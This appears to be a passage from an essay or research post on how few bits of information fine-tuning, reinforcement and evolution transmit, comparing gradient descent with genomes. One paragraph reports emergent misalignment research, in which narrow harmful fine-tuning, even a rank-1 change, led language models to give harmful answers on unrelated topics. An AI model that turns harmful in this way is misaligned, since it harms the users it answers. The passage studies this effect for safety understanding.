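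The pretrained model here acts as the decoder and holds nearly all the information. A single 28-bit seed could specify a decent Frostbite player because such players were already common among random networks. Similarly, pretraining makes good problem-solvers common among slightly altered versions of one model, so specifying one takes few bits.

Fine-tuning by reinforcement can also receive little information from each attempt, however many weights it adjusts. If the only feedback is whether an answer was right, each attempt supplies at most one bit about the task. The same reasoning limits the information gained by selecting among genomes. Morris and colleagues found that training on worked examples, which supply much more information, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance as reinforcement. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast evolution's handful of bits per generation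 with the much larger flow of information in gradient descent. That contrast therefore fits pretraining better than this kind of fine-tuning.

Small corrections can alter a model's general conduct as well as its skill. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples made language models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and a single rank-1 correction was enough to cause this. The pretrained model presumably already contained some representation of a malicious speaker, which the correction made more active. As with the compressed genomes, a change in answers does not by itself show a change in motivation. But the result suggests that changing a few parameters can make a model's broad dispositions better or worse if the model has already learned the relevant concepts.

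This resembles Byrnes's picture of the brain, in which a small inherited steering subsystem directs a large learned one. But a genome is fixed before the brain learns anything, while gradient descent chooses the 13 numbers after the model has learned its concepts and can fit them to wherever those concepts are. The same numbers would probably be useless in a model trained from different random weights, whereas a genome's contribution has to work in every new brain.
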